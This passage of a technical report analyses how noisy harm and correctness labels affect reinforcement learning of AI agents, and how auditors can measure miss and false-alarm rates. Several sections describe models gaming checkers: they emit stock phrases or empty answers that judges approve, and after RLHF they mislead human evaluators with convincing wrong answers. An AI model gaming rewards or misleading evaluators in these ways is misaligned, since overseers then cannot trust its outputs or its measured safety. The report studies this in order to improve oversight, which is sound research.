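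Most experiments on this loop reward correct answers, not harmlessness. A program or model, here called a checker, marks each answer to a maths or programming problem as right or wrong, and the model in training earns a reward for each answer marked right. To apply the results to harm labels, one can treat a wrong answer as a harm. Rewarding a wrong answer is then a missed harm, and withholding a reward for a correct answer is a false alarm, so *m*, *f* and the Youden index, *J*, keep their meanings. Applying the results this way is an inference, and it is weakest where the two settings differ most. Wrong answers are common early in training, whereas harms are usually rare. An agent can also avoid harm by declining a task, but a model can't solve a maths problem by declining it.

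### Random errors and the sign of *J*

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random errors affect group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker rewards some of them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

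If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − *f*, and a wrong one with probability *m*. The difference between the two is *J*. When *J* is positive, correct answers do better than wrong ones on average, so training moves the model towards them. When *J* is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, Rad and colleagues' simplest formula for its rate of change is

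d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign alone sets the direction. Its size affects the speed: at *J* = 0.5, the model needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with perfect labels. On this account, random errors delay learning without changing where it ends.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times and tested the trained models on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of those problems.

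| *J* | *m* (wrong programs rewarded) | *f* (correct programs not rewarded) | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory. Whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up is unknown, because training stopped after 1,410 steps.

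In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, wrongly granted rewards did more damage than wrongly withheld ones. Rad and colleagues therefore call them especially dangerous, but their formula suggests that the danger depends on how common wrong answers are. Early in training, a checker that withholds 70 percent of deserved rewards rewards only about 4 percent of answers, and σ is 0.19. A checker that accepts 70 percent of wrong answers rewards about 74 percent of all answers, and σ is 0.44. Learning is therefore about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker, according to the formula.

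At a true risk of 5 percent, the same calculation gives the opposite result. With *m* at 70 percent and no false alarms, σ is 0.12. With the rates swapped it is 0.45, so false alarms would slow learning nearly four times as much as misses. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about late training, when wrong answers have become rare. The remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/*t*² if *f* is zero, but only in proportion to 1/*t* otherwise. So for random errors about rare harms, designers should probably worry more about false alarms than misses, as they should when setting a threshold.

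### Where the theory of random errors falls short

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment but added it to their formula, where training settles at the point where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller *J* weakens the effect of the reward, so when the penalty is included, random errors lower final performance as well as slow training.

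*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and is the largest collection of evidence. In one study that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Noise-corrected updates can offset some of this loss if designers know the error rates.

Some models also tolerate far less noise than *J* suggests. In another reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a maths test when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were flipped (*J* = 0.2), against 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4.

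Random rewards, with *J* = 0, raised the maths score of one Qwen model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the general impression that training tolerates noisy rewards may come largely from one family of models.

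### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't make a random error more or less likely. Other errors depend on a property of the output, such as its format or wording, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. Gupta and Joshi call a wrongly granted reward exploitable if the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that exploitability affects the outcome more than how often the checker is wrong.

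The clearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Two language models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers over 500 training steps. With the perfect checker, both improved from about 20 percent of answers correct to roughly 90 percent. The table shows the results with the planted errors.

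| Planted error | Corresponding error in a harm label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in either direction | Random misses or false alarms | Mostly delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | False alarms the policy can avoid | Delay |
| Rejects every answer in English | False alarms on nearly everything at first | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Misses of near-harmless cases | Plateau below the usual level |
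| Accepts any answer containing a polite stock word | Misses the policy can trigger | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to a poor method | Misses the policy can trigger | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in these experiments was 85.6 percent with the perfect checker, 64.3 percent with the polite word, and 0.6 percent with the word linked to a poor method.

Error rates measured before training would not have predicted these outcomes. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, it passed few wrong answers at first but nearly all of them by about step 50. By then almost every answer earned a reward, *J* was close to zero, and the model had little left to learn from.

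The collapse is harder to explain, because *J* never became negative. A correct answer always earned a reward in that experiment, so wrong answers could at most be rewarded equally often. But Rad and colleagues' formula treats "correct" and "wrong" as options that a model can choose directly, whereas in practice the model chooses a way of working. An honest attempt at the sum earned a reward only when it succeeded, about one time in five at the start, while an answer with the trigger earned one every time. Training therefore favoured the trigger and the poor method that came with it. For the same reason, an agent could learn to prefer a careless method if nobody records the harm it causes but people do record the harm that a careful method occasionally causes.

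According to Egashira and colleagues, whether training plateaus or collapses depends on how often the untrained model already produces the trigger, and whether its answers with the trigger are better or worse than its average. If the trigger is common and goes with worse answers, training collapses. If it goes with better answers, training tends to plateau, since the model still learns some good behaviour along with the trigger. Rare triggers that go with worse answers mostly disappear before they do any damage.

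A checker that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that accepted wrong answers within some distance of the correct one, whether too high or too low. They then removed half of this range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The new checkers made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

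False alarms did less damage because the models learned to work around them. When the checker rejected everything in English, both models found ways to write that its language detector did not classify as English, and their arithmetic then improved. This worked because the language of an answer had nothing to do with the arithmetic. If a judge flags every answer on some subject, a model can't work around it, and Egashira and colleagues expect the model to make no progress there.

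### Error rates that drift with the policy

Policies also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that was susceptible to stock phrases that models use to begin their reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of such a phrase. With a different judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved.

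In a less extreme case, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Another checker accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83 percent of those from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. However, that comparison was between different models, not between stages of one model's training. For checkers that compare answers with a reference, Gupta and Joshi consider drift a hypothesis that still needs direct tests.

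Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for drift in ordinary programming tests and did not find it. A set of short Python tasks originally had about three tests each, which let some wrong programs pass. A later project added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps in each of ten runs, five with the original tests and five with the stricter ones.

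The model trained with the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the model trained with the strict tests. On new tasks, scored with the strict tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, and the data made a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. About 15 percent of the programs that the weak tests rewarded failed the strict ones, and this share hardly changed during training. It didn't grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models either, although only one had enough data to make this convincing.

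Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, and judged 48 percent to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the strict tests. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that the weak tests let existing mistakes through without causing new ones.

These results are consistent with the collapses if the outcome depends on how widely a trigger works. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas a stock phrase that a judge wrongly accepts works on every question. When correct and wrong programs for the same task both pass, they also earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn a more general trick.

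Zhang's result would be only partly reassuring for a system that learns to avoid harm. Missed harms that are specific to single tasks may not make the policy more dangerous, but they will still make it look safer than it is. These errors are at least easy to locate in advance. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and the share that wrongly passed predicted well where false passes would occur in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Finding a trigger that the policy has yet to discover is much harder, and requires new audits of its outputs as it changes.

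### When raters start to approve more errors

Training can raise the miss rate of human raters too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this in models that are now old. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. An evaluator with access to the story then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In another task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

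| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests per problem | Not listed here | 18.3 points higher |

These rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained models did not face harder questions. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the share of correct outputs barely changed. If the share of harms that raters missed rose in the same way, from 41 to 65 percent, and raters raised no false alarms, a 5 percent limit on reported risk would allow a true risk of 14.3 percent instead of 8.5 percent.

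The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model in training could rarely find the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only judge how convincing an argument sounded.

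Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story questions with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and no longer fell as reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the text, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two settings.

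The part of the original finding that still holds is that training is risky when the source of the reward can't check the facts. This can easily happen with harm labels, for example when a judge reads only a clinical agent's final answer. Training on such labels gives the agent an incentive to sound reassuring.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, provides similar evidence. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the highest rating from evaluators. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted, including unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). Because the researchers counted misleading statements rather than evaluators' mistakes, their results support the mechanism but can't show how far *m* would rise.

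### Harmless actions that never get a second chance

A missed harm encourages the agent to repeat the action, which gives people more chances to notice the harm. A false alarm leads the agent to avoid the action, so it collects no new data that could show the report was wrong.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*. They showed that any learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky or unfamiliar ones. This bias can look like a dislike of risk, but it comes entirely from which options the learner keeps trying.

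*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the learner tries an option less after poor early results but does not abandon it. The option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. On average, an early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after the ten further trials, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after the one. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59 percent of learners end with a negative average. The bias fades as the number of trials grows, but an agent that abandons an action altogether stops collecting the trials that would reduce it.

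Suppose the file-deletion agent tries a new action up to 20 times and abandons it for good after the first report of harm. The action's true risk is 1 percent, below the agent's limit of 5 percent. If the labels record every harm, the chance of at least one report in 20 trials is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰, where *q* is the reported risk.

| False-alarm rate | Reported risk | At least one report in 20 trials | Would unlimited data clear the action at a 5% limit? |
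|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18% | Yes |
| 2% | 3.0% | 45% | Yes |
| 5% | 6.0% | 71% | No |

Even with perfect labels, the agent would abandon this acceptable action 18 percent of the time by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it would abandon the action almost half the time, although a longer trial would show that the reported risk is below the limit. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the reported risk is above the limit, so a longer trial would not help.

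The same rule leaves too many dangerous actions in use when their harms are hard to see. Among actions with a true risk of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, only 8 percent get through 20 trials without a report if the labels catch every harm, but 30 percent do if the labels miss 60 percent of harms. The agent loses many safe actions and keeps a disproportionate number of actions whose harms often go unreported, so the miss rate in its later log will be higher than in its early trials.

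Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias against good options but also keeps the learner with bad ones for longer. If the bad options are harmful, the extra trials do real damage. Decoupled feedback, which collects judgements on actions other than those the policy takes, can supply some of the missing data without that damage. Another option is to investigate a report before acting on it. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 83 percent of reports about the action in the table would be false, so a careful check of the first one would usually show that no harm had occurred.

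## Measuring how often harm is missed or falsely reported

The calculations so far took the miss rate, *m*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, as given. To find them, designers have to learn what really happened in at least some of the logged cases or rely on assumptions about how the errors arise.

### The audit procedure

An audit starts with a written definition of harm, because *m* and *f* are undefined without one. For the file-deletion agent, a deletion might count as harmful if somebody needs the file within a year and cannot get it back within a day. The designers should decide how to treat borderline files, such as old drafts, before anyone looks at cases.

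They then divide the log into flagged tasks (those labelled "harmful") and unflagged ones, draw a random sample from each, and record the sampling rates. If they audit only flagged tasks, they can estimate how many flags are correct but not how many harms were missed.

Next, they remove the labels, mix the two samples and hand them to auditors. The auditors need a better method than the one that produced the labels, such as asking the files' owners and searching the backups. The auditors should not know which tasks were flagged, since they might look harder at those and overlook harm in the others.

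Finally, the designers calculate *m* and *f*, overall and for each action and type of case. Goldstein and colleagues do this with a logistic regression that predicts the recorded label from the true outcome, the group and the combination of the two. They can then test whether the rates differ between groups, but each extra variable requires more audited cases.

Measuring a judge's error rates separately for each type of case requires many more labelled cases. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated judges of AI agents and sorted the agents' runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, only 21 percent of the runs they wanted to assess belonged to a type with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80 percent did. But skipping the breakdown is risky, because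 error rates can vary widely between types. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges wrongly failed 12 to 16 percent of successful web tasks among the shortest third of runs, and 52 to 82 percent among the longest third.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent's log now holds 100,000 tasks, of which 500 are flagged, and the audit gives these results:

| Label | Tasks in log | Audited | Found harmful | Estimated harms in log |
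|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (flagged) | 500 | 200 | 160 | 400 |
| Harmless (unflagged) | 99,500 | 1,000 | 2 | 199 |

The log then contains about 599 harms. The labels missed 199 of them, so *m* is 33 percent. They also wrongly flagged about 100 of the roughly 99,400 harmless tasks, so *f* is 0.1 percent. Designers can use these two rates to adjust the recorded rate of harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing so.

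Each audited flagged task represents 2.5 tasks in the log, and each audited unflagged task represents 99.5. A designer who pooled the two samples without accounting for this difference would count 2 missed harms out of 162 and wrongly conclude that the miss rate is 1.2 percent. Epidemiologists call this error *verification bias*. It occurs when the label influences which cases are checked and the analysis ignores that influence.

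Designers who only want to know how often harm occurs may not need *m* and *f*, because the audit already estimates 599 harms directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared using human labels to check a model's exam answers directly with using them to measure a judge's error rates and then correct the judge's count. Measuring the judge took fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on one text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Even this comparison favoured the judge, since it ignored the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the judge on. Designers who train on the labels still need *m* and *f*.

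### Why misses are expensive to measure

The estimate of 33 percent is based on two tasks. Finding 2 harms in 1,000 tasks gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.72 percent for the true rate, by the standard exact method, or between 24 and 717 missed harms in the log. Even if the 400 caught harms were exactly right, *m* could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 64 percent. Under a 5 percent limit on reported risk, the agent's true risk tolerance could then be anywhere from about 5 to 14 percent. The audit gives a much narrower range for *f*, 0.07 to 0.13 percent, because it found 40 false alarms.

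This imbalance arises because harm is rare. Auditors have to examine about 500 unflagged tasks to find one missed harm. If they examined 10,000 and found 20, the range for *m* would still be 23 to 43 percent. If they examined 1,000 and found none, *m* could still be as high as 48 percent.

Designers can improve on this by sampling more heavily where they expect missed harms, as long as every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose the file server recorded failed attempts to open the deleted files after 5,000 of the unflagged tasks, and that those 5,000 include 160 of 200 missed harms. *Neyman allocation* makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Out of 1,000 audits, it would assign about 310 to these 5,000 tasks and 690 to the other 94,500. The resulting estimate would have about the same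 standard error as one from 2,500 untargeted audits.

That figure makes the method look a little better than it is. About three times out of four, the auditors would find no harm in the 690 tasks they check, and the estimate would leave out the 40 harms among the 94,500. Finding no harm in 690 tasks also wouldn't rule out 500 harms in the larger group. Targeting is good at measuring misses that leave some trace, but only a large number of audits can show that there are few misses that leave none.

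Targeting audits helps less when the outcome is common. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, auditing every case at the same rate gave only about 8 percent more variance than the ideal allocation. But a poor allocation can increase error substantially. When Choi and colleagues divided 200 labels equally among groups of very different sizes, the typical error in a model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when they divided the labels in proportion to group size.

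Ordinary confidence intervals also do not account for auditors checking results as they come in and stopping once the interval looks narrow enough. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated 95 percent intervals after every case. The intervals contained the true value throughout in only 53.5 percent of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5 percent, but they were wider.

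### Comparing several raters' labels

Another approach is to have several raters label the same cases and work out their error rates from how often they agree. The usual method, the *Dawid-Skene model* from 1979, gives each rater a separate *m* and *f* and assumes that raters err independently among cases with the same true outcome. Software usually fits the model by using the current error rates to estimate how likely each case is to be harmful, then using those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these two steps until neither set of estimates changes.

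With three raters one can solve it by hand. Suppose that raters A, B and C each label the same 10,000 tasks, selected because they looked risky:

| Who flags the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A | 2,600 |
| B | 2,400 |
| C | 2,000 |
| A and B | 1,520 |
| A and C | 1,160 |
| B and C | 1,040 |
| All three | 872 |

If A and B had nothing in common, they would both flag 0.26 × 0.24, or 6.24 percent of tasks. They both flag 15.2 percent, because both respond to real harm. The excess is 0.0896. For A and C it is 0.064, and for B and C it is 0.056. Under the model's assumptions, the excess for A and B equals

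*p*(1 − *p*)*J*_A *J*_B,

where *p* is the share of tasks that did harm, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Multiplying the two excesses that involve A and dividing by the third therefore leaves *p*(1 − *p*)*J*_A², which is 0.1024.

To separate *p* from *J*_A, one needs the number that all three flag. Take each label's difference from its rater's average, multiply the three differences for each task, and average over all tasks. The result is 0.0269, and it equals *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*_A *J*_B *J*_C. Squaring it and dividing by the product of the three pairwise excesses gives

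(1 − 2*p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2.25,

so *p* is 20 percent. Then *J*_A is the square root of 0.1024 / 0.16, or 0.8. Since A flags a share *f* + *Jp* of tasks, A's false-alarm rate is 0.26 − 0.16, or 10 percent, and the miss rate is also 10 percent. The same steps give miss rates of 20 percent for B and 40 percent for C, each with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Nobody had to find out what happened in a single task.

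The equation also has a solution at 80 percent, which would mean that all three raters are usually wrong. Excluding it requires assuming that raters do better than chance. Two raters would not be enough, because they supply only three independent counts for five unknowns (*p* and two error rates for each rater). Three raters supply seven counts for seven unknowns.

### Raters who share their mistakes

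Suppose that another 500 of the 10,000 tasks did harm that none of the raters could see, perhaps because the files were in an archive. The raters flag these tasks as often as they flag harmless ones. Every count in the table stays the same, so the model's estimates are still that 20 percent of tasks did harm and that A misses 10 percent of harms. In reality, 25 percent of tasks did harm and A missed 26 percent of the harms. Adding more raters who also can't see this harm would leave the estimates unchanged but make them look more certain.

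AI judges often err on the same cases, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this weakens a panel. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

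Dawid-Skene got 70.7 percent of the items right, against 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote, although it did slightly better than the vote on a test of another kind of reasoning. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. People disagree about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

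If designers can estimate an upper limit on how much the judges' errors depend on one another, they can replace the single estimate with a range. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5 percent, the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2 percent, and the range was 41.3 to 59.7 percent. Designers need other evidence, such as human labels, to set the limit, because they cannot infer it from the judges' verdicts alone. As the dependence grew in the simulations, the average error of the three-judge method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the error of a random human audit of 10 percent of cases stayed below 1 point. Ameur and colleagues recommend using the audit by default and the three-judge method as a supplementary check.

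### What noisy labels alone can reveal

Most logs have just one label per case. If *m* and *f* are the same everywhere, a few cases with known outcomes can be enough to estimate them. For example, if the agent deleted nothing in some tasks, any flags on those tasks are false alarms, and the share of those tasks flagged is *f*. The labels alone also give an upper limit on *f*. As long as *J* is positive, a group's reported risk is at least *f*, so if only 2 percent of some large group is flagged, *f* is at most 2 percent.

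This reasoning fails when the miss and false-alarm rates vary by case. Suppose 3 percent of archive deletions are flagged as harmful. The true risk could be 3 percent if the labels are perfect, 6 percent if half the harms are missed and there are no false alarms, or about 1 percent if no harms are missed and the false-alarm rate is 2 percent. The flagged share alone isn't enough to work out the true risk, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

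Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) show in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that solving the problem in general takes three independent noisy labels for each case, drawn with the same error rates. Fewer are not enough without further assumptions. The proof, which *InstanT* (2023) reproduces, again relies on counting. There are three unknown rates, but two labels give only two distinct numbers, which are how often one label is "harmful" and how often both are. A third label gives the third number, which is how often all three are "harmful".

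Since few designers can pay for three labels on every case, some algorithms instead use the labels on three very similar cases, on the assumption that these cases have the same true outcome and the same error rates. This can reveal an isolated mistake among correct labels, but not an error that the whole group shares. For example, the cases most similar to an archive deletion are other archive deletions, whose harms nobody reported either.

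### Two estimates of noise in safety data

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used such an algorithm on 11 datasets for training harmless language models and reported an average label error rate of 6.16 percent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in HH-RLHF at 39 percent. Both figures are percentages of labels that a program flagged as suspicious. People confirmed only some of the flagged labels in one study and none in the other.

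| | Zhu and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A label is suspect if it conflicts with | The labels of similar texts | The predictions of a model (using the program Cleanlab) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF | 15.11% (harmless portion) | 38.97% |
| Human check | 2,000 comments from another dataset | None reported |

The human check gave a very different result from the 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues had people re-examine 1,000 online comments whose toxicity labels the algorithm had flagged as suspect and 1,000 whose labels it had not. The reviewers found 415 errors among the flagged labels, so the algorithm was wrong about most of them. They found another 189 errors among the unflagged labels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detected 69 percent of the errors (415 out of 604).

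Like the 1.2 percent miss rate above, that calculation pools two samples drawn at very different rates. The algorithm flagged only 4.82 percent of the dataset's toxicity labels as suspect. When the samples are weighted to correct for this, the reviewers' judgments imply that about 20 percent of all the labels were wrong and that the algorithm found about a tenth of those. Some of the 20 percent may reflect different ideas of toxicity, since the original labels counted a comment as toxic if at least 30 percent of raters objected.

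The same paper also estimates the error rates without any true labels. For toxicity, it estimates a false-alarm rate of 29.7 percent and a miss rate of 22.7 percent. These rates cannot be right for the dataset as a whole, because they would mean that at least 29.7 percent of the comments are labelled toxic, and only about 14 percent are.

For HH-RLHF, both figures probably result more from the question raters answered than from careless rating. Zhu and colleagues labelled the less harmful conversation in each pair "harmless" and the other "harmful", and blame this step for most of the noise. By their estimate, the resulting labels had a Youden index of zero before cleaning. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they turned pairs into single labels, but they have 321,600 labels, twice the number of pairs in the training set, which suggests a similar split. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in the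 check by Kumar and colleagues are correct, such a split would make about 47 percent of the labels wrong as harm labels, so an estimate of 39 percent is unsurprising. SHP, the only other dataset for which Pan and colleagues report so much noise (48 percent), also consists of comparisons.

Designers should not use either headline figure as an error rate in the formulas for risk tolerance, because each is a share of all labels and does not separate misses from false alarms.

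### When the auditor is wrong too

These measurements assume that the auditor's verdict is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard method for measuring a judge's error rates and makes the same assumption explicitly. It counts the human answer as true, whether people agree at first or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If auditors make mistakes, the audit measures how often the labels disagree with the auditor, which may differ from how often the labels are wrong.

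The effect depends on whether the auditor and the labels make the same mistakes. The table shows what an audit of all 1,000 tasks in the original running example would find. The true values there are 20 percent for *m* and 2 percent for *f*.

| Auditor's errors | Apparent *m* | Apparent *f* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.0% |
| Misses 10% of harms, independently of the labels | 20% | 2.4% |
| Misses 10% of harms, all of which the labels also missed | 11% | 2.0% |
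| Wrongly finds harm in 1% of harmless tasks, independently | 32% | 2.0% |
| Wrongly finds harm in 1% of harmless tasks, all of which the labels also flagged | 17% | 1.0% |

Labels checked against an imperfect reference look less accurate than they are if their mistakes are independent of the reference's, and more accurate if the two share mistakes. Designers who don't know which is the case can calculate accuracy at both extremes. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic models in medicine, assuming first that the model and the imperfect reference labels agree as often as possible, and then that they disagree as often as possible.

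Shared mistakes are a particular danger when the auditor is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge. An AI auditor could likewise confirm a judge's label when both have missed the same harm.

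When harm is rare, even a careful auditor can distort the estimate of *m*. In the log of 100,000 tasks, an auditor who wrongly finds harm in one of every 500 harmless tasks would report about two missed harms per 1,000 unflagged tasks even if the labels had missed nothing. If one of the two finds was a mistake, removing it lowers the estimate of *m* from 33 to 20 percent.

A second auditor should re-examine those two tasks and a random sample of the 998 that the first auditor cleared. Rechecking only the surprising finds can lower the estimate but never raise it, because it can't find harms that the first auditor overlooked in the other tasks. Designers can measure the auditors' error rates by including cases whose outcome they already know, such as planted harms.

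## Correcting harm rates and setting limits under uncertain error rates

Once an audit has supplied the miss rate, *m*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, designers can work backwards from the share of cases labelled harmful to the share that really were. Subtracting *f* from both sides of *q* = *f* + *Jp* and dividing by *J* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / *J*.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the file-deletion agent's log of 100,000 tasks, 0.5 percent of tasks have a "harmful" label. With *m* at 33 percent and *f* at 0.1 percent, *J* is 0.669, so the true rate is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.669, or about 0.6 percent. The audit of that log had already found the same rate, so the formula is more useful for the next log, which nobody has audited. If 0.9 percent of next month's tasks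 have the label, the corrected rate is 1.2 percent, provided *m* and *f* have not changed.

### Sampling error and negative estimates

Dividing by *J* also magnifies every sampling error in the calculation. A judge with a *J* of 0.67 multiplies these errors by 1.5, and one with a *J* of 0.2 multiplies them by 5. The confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* accounts for three sources of error. Suppose the designers measured *m* on 100 tasks that they knew to be harmful and *f* on 1,000 that they knew to be harmless:

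| Source of error | Cases behind it | Standard error in the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 100,000 logged tasks | 0.03 points |
| Miss rate | 100 harmful tasks | 0.04 points |
| False-alarm rate | 1,000 harmless tasks | 0.15 points |

Together they give a standard error of 0.16 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. The uncorrected figure of 0.5 percent is only 0.1 points too low, so here the correction increases the typical error. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner that found the same problem in studies of disease. With ten times as many audited cases, the standard error would fall to 0.06 points and the correction would be worth making.

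Designers can also reduce the error by choosing the right mix of harmless and harmful cases to audit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends auditing about (1/*q* − 1)√(*f*/*m*) harmless cases for each harmful one, which is 11 in this example.

The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimate of *f*. If only 0.15 percent of tasks in a later log have the "harmful" label, and the audit found two false alarms among its 1,000 harmless tasks instead of one, the estimate is −0.07 percent. The usual remedy is to cut the estimate and its interval off at zero. The upper end of the interval is then more useful than the estimate, because an estimate of zero obtained this way doesn't mean that no harm occurred.

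### Adding a correction from audited cases

Designers can also correct the rate without using *m* and *f*. Suppose auditors re-examine 2,000 tasks drawn at random from the log. Of these, 10 are labeled harmful, but the auditors find 12 harms. The labeled rate in this sample is therefore 0.1 percentage points too low, and adding this difference to the whole log's labeled rate of 0.5 percent gives 0.6 percent. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI).

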